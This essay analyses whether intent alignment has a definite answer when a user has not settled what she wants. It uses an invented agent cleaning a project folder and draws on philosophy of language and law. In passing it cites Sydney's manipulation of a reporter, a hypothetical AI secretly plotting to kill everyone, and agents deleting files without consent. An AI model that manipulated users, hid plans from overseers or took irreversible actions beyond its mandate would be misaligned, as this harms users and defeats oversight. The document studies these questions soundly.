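# Is intent alignment still a well-defined goal when people have not settled what they want?

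## What intent alignment asks for, and how a want can be unsettled

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. AI safety researchers treat intent alignment as one part of the larger problem of building powerful AI systems that behave as people want. It concerns only what the system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. The definition assumes that the user wants something, but people often hand over a task before they have decided everything about it. Researchers disagree about how the definition applies in such cases, and in particular about whether "it is trying to do what she wants" is still either true or false when the system is working on a point its user has not settled.

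### Christiano's definition

The definition of intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or foresee one without knowing that H would mind. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would therefore do a better job without being more aligned.

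Intent alignment is narrower than what most people would hope for from an AI system. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) start from the wider goal of an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants. They describe a way of splitting this goal into two steps, first getting the agent to intend the right thing and then making it competent at carrying out its intentions. They think the benefit of solving the first step is that any errors the agent makes will be mistakes rather than malicious acts.

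Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto*, not *de re*. These terms from the philosophy of language distinguish two ways of reading a sentence about someone's attitudes. Read de re, "A is trying to do what H wants" means that A is trying to bring about the particular thing H wants. Read de dicto, it means that A's goal is to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The de re reading is false, because A is trying to get apples. The de dicto reading is true, and Christiano calls the behaviour aligned. He grants that one could defend the de re reading, but he likes it less because it includes many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques.

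On the de dicto reading, A can be intent-aligned and still be wrong about what H wants. It is less clear that the reading works when H has no settled want. In the store, A can be wrong because H prefers oranges. If H had looked at both kinds of fruit and not decided, there would seem to be nothing for A to be right or wrong about.

Christiano writes that an aligned AI would also be trying to do what H wants when it comes to clarifying H's preferences. It would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. But he calls his definition of alignment "extremely imprecise". He doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and he finds "what H wants" to be "even more problematic than 'trying'". He considers clarifying that expression part of the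 alignment problem, and he does not expect anyone to build an AI that tries to do what H wants until its meaning is clearer.

### Who the user is

Christiano's "operator" is the person the system serves, more commonly called the "user". It is less clear how many people the word covers. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano restated the definition under the name "intent alignment", and within a few sentences he moved from what "you" want to what "we" want and then to what humanity wants, contrasting human flourishing with the aims of an AI that wants paperclips. Kenton and colleagues ask directly whether the target should be an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity.

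When a system has several users, what they want as a group can be incomplete simply because they disagree. Nau's decision theory paper *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* gives this as one reason not to assume that a complete ranking of the options exists. A single user is a cleaner test case. If only one person gave the system its task and her preference on some point is still missing, either she has not conveyed it or she does not have one.

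### Four points in one request

Mara is about to hand a research project over to a colleague. She tells an AI agent, a system that can open, move, rename and delete files on its own, to "clean up the project folder before the handover". Her instruction leaves most of the job unspecified, and different parts are unspecified for different reasons.

Research on human-computer interaction offers a way to sort them. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and coded, among other things, what each design presupposes about the details that users leave out. They use the idea of conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be true for the world to match what the user intends. We can then ask of any open detail whether some ways of filling it in would meet those conditions and others would not. Ram and colleagues apply the resulting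 categories to designs, because a paper's description of a system does not reveal what its users had in mind. Mara is an invented user, so we can stipulate her state of mind and apply the categories to her directly.

Mara wants the file names to give the date and then the name of the experiment, but she did not think to mention it. Her conditions of satisfaction do discriminate between file names, so an agent that names the files after their authors has not given her what she wants. Ram and colleagues call such a detail *underexpressed*, meaning that the intent is complete but its expression is not. A plainer name is unstated intent, which covers both people who forgot to say what they want and people who cannot put it into words. For example, the parent in one of the reviewed systems may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to give the criteria.

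Mara does not care what order the subfolders appear in, as long as it is reasonable, so there is no hidden answer for the agent to find. This report calls that indifference. Ram and colleagues call it *underconstrained*, and their example is a user who adds a sound to a 3D audio scene by voice command and leaves its volume and placement open.

Mara has not decided what should happen to her old drafts. She wants a tidy folder, because her colleague will have to find her way around in it, but she also wants a record of how she reached her results. The drafts are clutter, and they are also most of that record. Ram and colleagues call such a detail *indeterminate*. The user's conditions of satisfaction do not yet distinguish between the options, but she is not indifferent. Faced with the alternatives, she would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition as she did so.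 That last claim is about how the gap closes, and one can accept that the gap exists without accepting it. The term "unresolved preference" leaves open how the gap closes.

An unresolved preference is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases Mara has no answer to give. Ram and colleagues trace both to what the philosopher Michael Bratman called the partiality of intention: a person can commit to an end without settling every detail of how to achieve it. They distinguish the two by whether the user needs to settle the detail at all. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield draw a related distinction between holding two options to be equally preferable and having no preference between them, and warn that people use "indifferent" for both. Suppose you cannot choose between bowling and a picnic, and then learn that the tram fare to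 the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If you had held the two to be exactly equal, the ten cents would make you choose bowling, but many people would still be unable to choose. Similarly, learning that deleting the drafts would free a little disk space would not resolve Mara's difficulty over them. This attitude can be painful (Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, uses the phrase "tortured ambivalence"), but Mara's is mild, and she has not thought the question through.

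The folder also holds the only copy of another team's raw data. Mara has no doubt that she wants it kept, though she did not say so. A want can therefore be settled without being stated. The other team would also mind losing the data, but under Christiano's definition their wishes affect whether the agent is aligned with Mara only because she wants the data kept.

### No fact, or a fact the agent has not found

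A want can be unsettled even when no two wishes conflict. Suppose Mara had made up her mind and told the agent to delete the old drafts. A draft from two years ago is old and the one she edited this morning is not, but last month's version, half of which survives in the final text, could be counted as either. "Old draft" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, on which the uncertainty in such cases is intrinsic because it comes from the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not from the interpreter's ignorance.

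Vagueness differs from ambiguity in how the speaker can resolve it. If "the project folder" could mean the copy on Mara's laptop or the one on the shared drive, she can say which she meant, reporting an intent she already had but had not stated. If she says that "old" means older than thirty days, she draws a line that did not exist before. Philosophers disagree about whether a statement about a borderline case is true, false or neither, but this contrast holds whoever is right.

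The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of obesity because people cannot tell by looking at him whether he is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, try other tests. A case is relatively borderline if the methods tried so far have not settled it but some other method would. It is absolutely borderline if no possible method of inquiry could settle it.

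From the agent's position, Mara's naming scheme is like the boy before his mother does the calculation. The request does not reveal it, but her older folders might, and a question to her would. The drafts are another matter. The agent could read every message Mara has ever sent and still not discover what she wants done with them, because there is no one thing that she wants done. Where there is no fact about whether an option is what the user wants, as opposed to a fact hidden from the system, her intent is indeterminate. Unresolved preferences and vagueness are the two main sources of this. (The term is therefore wider than the category of the same name in Ram and colleagues, which takes in only the unresolved preferences.)

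A system that is unsure what to do may not be able to tell which of these situations it is in. Nau gives both as reasons to drop the assumption that a person's preferences are complete, since we may have only partial information about them, or the person may have a limited ability to discriminate between options. Much of the technical work has concentrated on missing information. According to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), machine-learning research on alignment tends to treat intent as "latent but stable", something a system can recover through interaction, whereas researchers in human-computer interaction treat it as something people construct through reflection and comparison.

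An agent that wrongly assumes there is a hidden fact about Mara's view of the drafts will keep searching for it. The opposite mistake is to conclude too quickly that there is no fact to find, and an agent that does this will give her file names she dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second mistake with the question "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" It can be answered by tracing down from the rib cage, though it sounds like a question with no answer.

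### Admissible completions

Decision theory has a precise way to represent incomplete preferences, which Bales and colleagues describe in their account of work by Hare. Suppose a person prefers A+ (A with a small bonus) to A, and has no preference between B and either of them. Filling in the missing comparisons in every way that is consistent with her existing preferences produces a list of complete rankings, called her "coherent completions". In one, B is level with A+ and both are above A. In another the order is A+, A, B, and in another it is A+, B, A. Every completion ranks A+ above A because she already has that preference.

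We can treat a task the same way. An admissible completion of Mara's request is a full specification of the task that her actual attitudes don't rule out, whether or not the agent knows those attitudes. So every admissible completion requires file names that begin with the date, although the agent has yet to find this out, and every one requires that the raw data be kept. Every one also allows any reasonable order of subfolders, because Mara doesn't care which is used, and a specification that allowed only alphabetical order would misdescribe what she wants. The settled part of the task is what all admissible completions have in common.

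The completions differ on the drafts. Suppose Mara could settle the matter in favour of either tidiness or the record, and the agent has three options. The table gives invented values for how well each option would serve her, where 5 or more counts as satisfying her.

| If this wins | Delete the drafts | Archive the drafts | Leave the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The record | −100 | 7 | 9 |

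Deleting the drafts is the best option if tidiness matters more to Mara and a disaster if the record does. Leaving them satisfies her only if the record matters more. Archiving them is not the best option in either row, but it reaches 5 in both, so it satisfies her either way. An action *determinately satisfies* a user if it gives her what she wants on every admissible completion.

Using only two rows is a simplification, since Mara might end up keeping the drafts behind her main results and deleting the rest. We also stipulate that a single scale measures her satisfaction whichever way she makes up her mind. We need that assumption to compare the 10 with the −100, but not to check whether an option satisfies her in a given row, which only requires comparing a number in that row with 5.

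The rows also don't come with probabilities. If Mara had privately decided in favour of the record, the agent could sensibly ask how likely each row was to be true. She has not decided, so neither row is true of her yet. The agent may still be able to estimate which way she would go if she thought about it for an hour, but it would be predicting a decision she has not made.

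## The argument that unsettled intent leaves "aligned" neither true nor false

The agent has to do something with Mara's drafts, even if that is only leaving them where they are. Suppose it archives them. On Christiano's definition the agent is aligned if it is trying to do what Mara wants, but she has not yet settled whether she wants the drafts archived, deleted or left alone. A sceptic can argue from this that the question of the agent's alignment has no answer here:

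1. A system is aligned with its user on some point of a task if it is trying to do what she wants on that point, and misaligned if it is not.
2. On some points there is no fact about whether a given option is what she wants.
3. If there is no fact about whether an option is what she wants, there is no fact about whether a system that picks it is trying to do what she wants.
4. So on those points there is no fact about whether the system is aligned.

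This argument is about truth conditions, the conditions the world has to meet for a sentence to be true. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes a different complaint, that researchers use the word "alignment" without a shared definition. Someone who accepted Christiano's definition in full and applied it to a single user would still have to answer the sceptic.

Premise 2 has to exclude cases where the user is indifferent. Mara has no preference for alphabetical order over other orders for her subfolders, but an agent that sorts them alphabetically has still given her what she wants. Ludwig Wittgenstein observes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that tennis has no rule for how high one throws the ball, but nobody concludes that a high throw is neither legal nor illegal. The argument applies only when the user would care which option the system picks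 and has not settled on one.

Unsettled intent might make the claim that an agent is aligned false, rather than neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell held that "the present king of France is bald" is false because part of what it asserts is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that, since there is no king, the question of its truth does not arise. Someone who sides with Russell could hold that "the agent is doing what Mara wants with the drafts" is false whatever the agent does, because there is nothing she wants done with them. But then an agent that archived the drafts and an agent that deleted them would be equally misaligned, and the definition would give a developer no reason to build one rather than the other.

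### Some points or all of them

This is the local version of the argument, because premise 2 covers only some points of a task. In a global version, premise 2 would cover all points, so there would never be a fact about what anyone wants, and no system would ever be aligned or misaligned.

The local version leaves most of Mara's request alone. If the agent deletes the other team's raw data, knowing that she wants it kept, it is misaligned, and her indecision about the drafts doesn't change that. It is harder to say when an agent is aligned with her on the task as a whole. An agent that gets every settled point right has still done something with the drafts, and we have to decide whether that counts for it, against it or not at all. So even the local version makes "aligned" harder to apply, while leaving many verdicts of "misaligned" intact. (One could confine the definition to points where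 a lot is at stake, or count a statement as true if it holds on every admissible completion. Both proposals take the local version for granted and try to limit the damage.)

The global version would be much worse for intent alignment, so it matters which of the two the grounds for premise 2 actually support.

### Games, parks and parts of a person

Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

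Presumably nothing in the speaker's mind ruled out dice, but it is unclear what follows from that. His objection sounds like a correct report of what he meant, and most people would side with him. Read that way, the example shows that a want can be settled without the person ever having thought about it, like Mara's wish to keep the raw data. One could instead say that there was no fact about dice until he objected. The example would support the sceptic better if Wittgenstein had taught the children a card game played for matchsticks and the speaker hadn't known whether to object.

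The remarks around the example support premise 2 more directly. Wittgenstein says we do not know the boundaries of the concept "game" because nobody has drawn any, and that this is not ignorance. He adds that if someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. Mara could say the same to an agent that offered her the thirty-day rule for "old" drafts.

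Wittgenstein thought an instruction could be useful without a precise boundary. He reports Gottlob Frege's view that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all, and asks whether it is then senseless to tell someone in a city square to "stand roughly there". It plainly isn't, since someone who walks off to the next street has disobeyed, while someone who stops a step to the left has not. The question of whether someone obeyed lacks a factual answer only in cases between these two, so the example supports the local version of the argument and is evidence against the global one.

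Wittgenstein does describe a worse case. Several sharp rectangles can match a blurred red one, but if the colours in the original merge without any outline, you might as well draw a circle or a heart. He thinks people who look for definitions in ethics or aesthetics are in this position. If Mara had asked the agent to make her project "admirable", most of her request might have been unsettled. But his point is about certain words and does not apply to everything a person wants.

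Wittgenstein's examples are mostly about the meanings of words, while premise 2 is about wants. H. L. A. Hart, who brought the insights of Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin into legal philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, partly connects the two. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he says that lawmakers don't know all the situations that will come up, so their aims are relatively indeterminate. His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The lawmakers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have already decided that quiet matters more than letting those in. They did not anticipate a child with an electric toy car, so they have not settled whether to give up some quiet for the child's pleasure. When they do settle it, Hart says, they make their original aim more determinate and incidentally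 settle what "vehicle" means in the rule.

This is close to Mara's situation. If asked what they had wanted for toy cars, the lawmakers would have to choose between competing interests, because they had made no earlier choice to report. But Hart explicitly limits this claim to some cases. The lawmakers' aim is settled for the motorcycle, and how much remains open varies with the subject. A legislature that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" has settled only the extremes, whereas a rule against killing leaves little open, because few circumstances incline us to see a killing differently. Hart also complains that legal theorists tend either to ignore the indeterminacy of rules or to exaggerate it.

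Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the 1958 debate between Hart and his best-known opponent, Lon Fuller. Hart defended a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty, while Fuller insisted that the language of a rule, by itself, could never determine any legal outcome. Fuller's claim is about language, although it sounds like the global version of the argument. The words "clean up the project folder" don't specify that the agent should keep the raw data, but Mara still wants it kept. Fuller could be right about every rule even if there were no gaps in what anyone wants.

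Hart's gaps come from questions that nobody had faced. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post that mostly sets out the ideas of the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, finds another source in conflict within the person. Its toy model of a person or group H consists of several parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What H wants" could then mean what the mechanism puts out, what the individual parts want, or what a better mechanism would put out, one that left no part worse off than it had to be. The post gives examples of how the first two readings go wrong:

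- An assistant that serves the output of the mechanism hears that you want to be more productive at work, and makes you stop caring about your friends and family.
- An assistant that serves the parts hears that you want a holiday with your partner. It works out that on reflection you would rather break up, and books somewhere horrible to bring this about.

Kulveit gives the real example of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as obvious misalignment. But the reporter presumably also wanted a shocking story, and on that reading of his intent, the chatbot served him fairly well. Kulveit concludes that a developer with no explicit view of how a system should handle such conflicts in what a user wants may end up with almost any behavior.

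I don't think the Sydney case shows that there was no fact about what the reporter wanted.

He wanted to stay married and he wanted a story. Both facts look definite enough, but it is unclear which desire "what he wants" refers to. Mara's case goes further, because her wish for a tidy folder conflicts with her wish for a record over the same files. But Kulveit's three readings should agree where all of a person's parts want the same thing, and both of Mara's wishes are compatible with keeping the raw data. Kulveit's model would support the global version only for someone whose parts agreed on nothing.

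### Kripke's sceptic

The only argument that extends to the global version comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when asked for 68 plus 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5 to be faithful to what you meant.

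Your past sums don't rule out that you meant quus, since plus and quus agree on all of them. Citing a rule you learned for adding doesn't help, because you learned it in words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too. Nor does it help that you were always disposed to answer 125. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows only what you would say, not what you ought to say given what you meant. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

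The sceptic's argument does not depend on arithmetic. Mara has always wanted raw data kept, but she has never considered this particular data. The sceptic can ask what makes her want apply to it, since a contrived want that excludes it would fit her history equally well. If the argument is sound, no want is ever settled.

It also proves far more than the critic of intent alignment needs. It would leave no fact about whether a human colleague did what Mara asked, or about what the critic means by "aligned". A developer who gave up intent alignment for some other goal would have to state that goal in words, and the sceptic would be waiting there as well. (Many scholars also deny that Wittgenstein held the view Kripke finds in him.)

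Kripke's Wittgenstein still talks about meaning after giving up truth conditions. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus by "+", which is roughly when her answers agree with those of her community. We could treat intent the same way and call an agent aligned when people who know Mara would agree that it is trying to do what she wants. They would agree about the raw data but probably not about the drafts, so the local gap would remain even after we had answered the global sceptic.

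### Whether there is a fact about what you want overall

AI safety researchers have also argued about the global version, for example in the comments on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post about whether advanced AI systems would share human concepts. One comment, by Charlie Steiner, compares people to thermostats. You can interpret a thermostat as wanting the right temperature at its sensor, in the room or across the whole world, and its behaviour does not determine which interpretation is correct. Steiner thinks that interpreting humans is similarly an act of "story-telling, not just a question of fact".

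Defending the comparison in the replies, Steiner pointed out that it is hard to say what a human being's goal is. If your goal is to survive, driving a car is an irrational habit you picked up from your culture, but it may be sensible if your goal is more complicated. Another commenter replied that there does seem to be a fact about what you want overall, even if it is hard to predict. Without one, the commenter said, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with you, and so no alignment problem.

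That commenter accepts the sceptic's conditional but denies its first half. Steiner was not persuaded by the appeal to how things seem, because more than one combination of goals and degree of rationality fits a person's behaviour. The commenter answered that this only limits what we can infer from behaviour alone. The commenter added that we also know humans evolved and have some information about their brains, and that the values could exist even if we couldn't infer them. Steiner replied that knowing we evolved helps only if you already know what evolved creatures tend to want.

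The commenter is right that failing to find a fact about what someone wants overall does not show that there is none, but it does not show that there is one either. Even if Steiner is wrong about what people want overall, the local version could still be true. Mara may have definite wants about her life, her project and nearly all of her folder, and still have none about the drafts.

Steiner would also reject the conditional. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in his *Reducing Goodhart*, is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. Researchers often describe the danger as an AI system's estimate of human values diverging from the true ones. Steiner drops the true values and compares different inferred sets of values with each other. An AI can still behave badly in his account, for example by modelling people in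 a way they disapprove of or by settling conflicts between models of them in a way they don't like. He grants that this is self-referential and finds it acceptable.

So an alignment problem can still exist when there is no single true answer about what a person wants. But Steiner's criteria still rely on facts about what people disapprove of and dislike. A sceptic who denied those facts too could reject the criteria, and they would not settle any point on which Mara had no such reaction.

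### How wrong a system can be and still be trying

The word "trying" in Christiano's definition also has unclear cases. Before he wrote *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he discussed it at length with Wei Dai in a forum thread. One example was an AI that causes suffering in minds it simulates because it has failed to learn that its user would object. Christiano said that such an AI is aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants but makes a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it knows the user doesn't want that, which is why it keeps the plot secret.

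Dai replied that errors about a user's values vary widely, and that some must be bad enough that Christiano would no longer say the system was trying to do what the user wants, though Dai did not know which. He suggested measuring alignment by how much of the greatest possible value the system would achieve with unlimited computing power.

Christiano rejected this because it would not describe how a system behaves in the real world with an imperfect model of its user. He did not have a more formal definition and thought there might be no sharp line between success and failure. He came closest by suggesting that an aligned system with infinite computing power and perfect information about its operator might output the best decisions according to the operator's "preferences", a word he used as a placeholder for a concept nobody had yet defined.

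Dai's question would arise even if Mara had made up her mind about everything. If she had decided to keep the drafts and the agent deleted them because it misread one message, it would still have been trying to do what she wants. If its picture of "what Mara wants" had so little to do with her that it amounted to freeing disk space, we would no longer say it was trying to do what she wants, and there are cases in between. But an error is a difference between the agent's picture and what she wants, and she hasn't settled what she wants done with the drafts, so there is nothing to compare the picture with. A precise limit on tolerable error would therefore not decide that case. Perfect information about her wouldn't decide it either, because there is nothing for Christiano's placeholder to stand for.

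### Trying to find what isn't there

The best reply to the sceptic uses Christiano's de dicto reading, on which an aligned system's goal is to do what the user wants, whatever that turns out to be. People can try to find things that don't exist. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to find Vulcan, a planet that Urbain Le Verrier believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury, but there is no such planet.

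Suppose the agent wrongly believes that Mara has decided about the drafts, and reads through her messages to learn what she decided. It is trying to do what she wants, just as the astronomers were trying to find Vulcan. So premise 3 is false on the de dicto reading, because there can be a fact about what the agent is trying to do without a fact about what Mara wants. Premise 3 looks right on the de re reading, since an agent cannot be trying to bring about the particular thing she wants if there is no such thing. Christiano preferred the de dicto reading for other reasons, but it also lets his definition avoid this objection.

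The protection depends on the agent wrongly believing that Mara has decided what she wants. Suppose instead that it finds a message in which she says she hasn't decided. An astronomer who knows that Vulcan doesn't exist can still point a telescope at where it was supposed to be, but she is no longer looking for the planet. Similarly, an agent that knows there is nothing in particular Mara wants done with the drafts seems unable to try to do what she wants with them.

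Defenders of the de dicto reading might answer that people sometimes try to do what they believe is impossible, as when someone heaves at a locked door to prove that it won't open. It is debatable whether that counts as trying to open the door, but the person at least knows what an open door would look like and can push in the direction that would open it. The agent has no such idea of what success with the drafts would be. If Mara has no want about them, then deleting, archiving or leaving them can't be a better or worse attempt at what she wants.

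The rejoinder is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that knowing more about the user makes an assistant better without making it more aligned. Here the ignorant agent counts as aligned on the drafts, but the definition no longer applies to the better-informed one because of what it has learned.

A defender can still say that the informed agent has something to aim at, because Mara has other wants about the task besides those about the drafts. Perhaps she would hate to lose her record without warning, or wants people to consult her about anything she hasn't decided. Christiano's aligned AI already tries to follow its user's wishes about asking questions. If Mara has settled how she wants the agent to handle her indecision, an agent that knows she is undecided can try to do that.

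This works only where Mara has such wants, and she may not. She may never have considered whether she would like an agent to interrupt her over old drafts. Kulveit's post makes a similar point, that bringing in preferences over preferences moves the conflict to those preferences, where there may again be many ways for a person to settle. If Mara is undecided about both the drafts and how the agent should treat her indecision, the de dicto reply no longer works.

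Christiano already allows that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if the assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H. That exception concerns something missing in the assistant, but he could extend it to the drafts, where the user has no settled intent. "Aligned" would then be undefined for what the agent does with the drafts but would still apply to what it does with the raw data.

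## The reply that only the high-stakes parts need to be settled

A defender of intent alignment can accept that the definition doesn't cover Mara's drafts but argue that this isn't a problem. The defender says a user's wants only need to be settled where the stakes are high, and that in those cases they are settled.

### What intent alignment was supposed to rule out

In the AXRP (2021) interview, Christiano's stereotypical bad case is an AI "working at cross purposes to humanity". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says he has a "slightly narrow conception" of the alignment problem. It leaves out most of what people worry about and covers the case where developers try to build an AI that does what we want and get one that isn't even trying to.

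We can recognise such a system without knowing everything its users want. An agent that knowingly deleted the other team's raw data would be working against Mara on every admissible completion of her request. People have not settled what a good future would look like either, but it is hard to think of a way they could settle it that would leave them wanting the world turned into paperclips.

Christiano comes close to giving this reply himself. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, he distinguishes two meanings of an AI that "learns what I want". An ambitious system learns your preferences about the distant future well enough to keep pursuing them if you died tomorrow. A narrow one learns, for example, that you are trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and don't want to inconvenience anyone. The ambitious system must handle questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how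 to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano thinks that in many of these cases there is unlikely to be "a unified notion of 'what I want'". This is close to the sceptic's premise that there is sometimes no fact about what a person wants.

Christiano still defends the narrow system. People have many clear instrumental goals, which they pursue because they help with other goals, and one of them is to stay in effective control of the AI systems they deploy. An AI could learn such goals and pursue them with all its ingenuity, without making inferences about "cases where humans have conflicting intuitions". He acknowledges the worry that this won't be enough, because we will eventually want machines to carry out plans far beyond anything people would think of. Part of his answer is that the systems can keep consulting their users as circumstances change.

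Another defender of a narrow target goes further. In a comment on *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Seth Herd, this person calls the idea of an AI aligned with human values "confused and ultimately incoherent". The commenter argues that people with different experiences end up with different values, so there is no complete and consistent set for the AI to learn, and therefore expects companies to build AIs aligned with the intent of individual users. But the commenter also asks what has to be added to a person's behaviour before "what the human actually wants" is well-defined, and that question applies to Mara as much as to humanity.

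### High stakes without agreement

More precisely, the defender claims that on every high-stakes point of a task, the system must avoid the same options under every admissible completion. Whether this is true depends on how we measure stakes.

We could measure the stakes by how much an option's value varies between completions. Deleting the drafts is worth 10 if Mara decides in favor of tidiness and −100 if she decides in favor of the record, so its value varies by 110. But destroying the raw data is equally bad whichever way she decides. If it is worth −1000 in both cases, its value varies by 0, so this measure assigns no stakes to the worst thing the agent could do. It also finds high stakes only where the completions disagree, which makes the defender's claim false wherever there are any stakes.

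The defender needs a measure of how much the choice matters within a single completion, such as the gap between the best option and the worst. Christiano uses a similar measure in *Low-stakes alignment*, where ρ is a bound on how much the AI's choice of output now can change the expected value of the future, assuming the AI is aligned from then on. If the AI makes k decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results, it can do at most about ρk damage in that time. Stakes are low when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

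The table compares the two measures on three points in Mara's request. The values for the drafts are the same as before. For the other two points, suppose that keeping the raw data is worth 10 and that any reasonable order of subfolders is also worth 10.

| Point | How much the value of deleting or reordering varies across completions | Gap between best and worst option if tidiness wins | Gap if the record wins |
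|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Old drafts | 110 | 10 | 109 |
| Subfolder order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When stakes are measured by the gap, the raw data is a high-stakes point on which the completions agree, as the defender said. But the drafts are also a high-stakes point if the record takes priority, and there the completions disagree. Deleting the drafts is the best option on one completion and the worst on the other, so the claim is false as a general rule. Mara's case isn't unusual, since someone who can't decide whether to sell her house is probably undecided partly because so much depends on it.

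The last two columns also show a problem with restricting the definition to high-stakes points. Suppose we call a point high-stakes when the gap is above 50. Then the drafts are high-stakes if the record takes priority and low-stakes if tidiness does. Mara hasn't decided between them, so there is no fact about whether the drafts are high-stakes for her or whether the restricted definition applies to them. The defender could count a point as high-stakes if it is high-stakes on any admissible completion. That is a sensible precaution, but the restricted definition would then cover the drafts, which are a counterexample to it.

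Christiano's use of the low-stakes case doesn't help the defender much. He divides the alignment problem roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and says researchers know how to define the low-stakes part but not quite how to formulate the catastrophic part. He also warns that a situation can be very risky even when every individual decision is low-stakes, because things can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand. The agent could merge or discard several hundred of Mara's notes, none of which she would miss individually, and leave her with no record of how she reached her results. A defender who checked the stakes one note at a time would never find a point where Mara needed to settle what she wanted.

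The weaker claim that every admissible completion rules out some disasters still holds. That is enough to handle an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, but it doesn't help with an agent that is about to delete Mara's drafts.

### A want about not being bypassed

The defender can repair the reply as the defender of the de dicto reading did, by appealing to Mara's second-level wants, which are her wants about how the agent should handle her indecision. The relevant one here is that nobody destroy her drafts without her involvement.

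If she has it, suppose she would mind an unauthorised deletion enough to take 6 off its value. Deleting the drafts without asking her is now worth 4 if tidiness wins and −106 if the record does. Both are below the 5 that counts as satisfying her, so the deletion fails to satisfy her on every admissible completion, and an agent that knows this and does it anyway is misaligned. The repair depends on how much she minds. If unauthorised deletion took off only 3, it would still satisfy her whenever tidiness won, and the completions would disagree again. The defender therefore has to say either that she minds a great deal or that no result is acceptable unless she is consulted, however tidy it is.

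Christiano had already relied on wants of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people with things like correcting its mistakes, staying informed about its behaviour and clarifying their own preferences. He thinks an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that she wants the off button to work and doesn't want to be lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI safety, suggested that such predictions only seem easy to humans. Christiano answered that it is fairly easy to judge from a plan's description whether it misleads someone, at least compared with inventing a deceptive plan. Similarly, the agent may be unable to predict what Mara will decide about the drafts but still easily predict how she would react to learning that they were gone.

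An example in Herd's post separates the two levels. A good employee may be quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but won't arrange cover for the boss's work for the next month without asking. The boss would probably dislike having someone else make the decision, even if it was the right one. Here the boss has a definite wish for a vacation and the employee knows it, but the boss still wants to be consulted. The wish to be consulted doesn't depend on a gap in what the boss wants, so it can remain when there is one.

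The same distinction appears in the design of AI agents. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, has models choose whether to act, refuse, request missing information, or ask for authorisation when an action is feasible and specific enough but needs the user's explicit permission. Asking Mara for information about the drafts would be a little odd, since it assumes she has an answer, whereas asking for her permission assumes only that the decision is hers. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls the missing permission an "authority gap" and proposes that the agent prepare everything, state exactly what it is about to do and what will change, and then wait for approval.

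An agent that respects second-level wants has to notice when a user hasn't committed herself. Suppose Mara had said in passing that the old drafts could probably go. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguish a tentative intention from a committed one, so most would treat the remark as an instruction.

### Whether Mara has such a want

Almost anyone would want a say over their drafts, but if we assume that Mara does, we risk attributing a want to her because the definition requires one.

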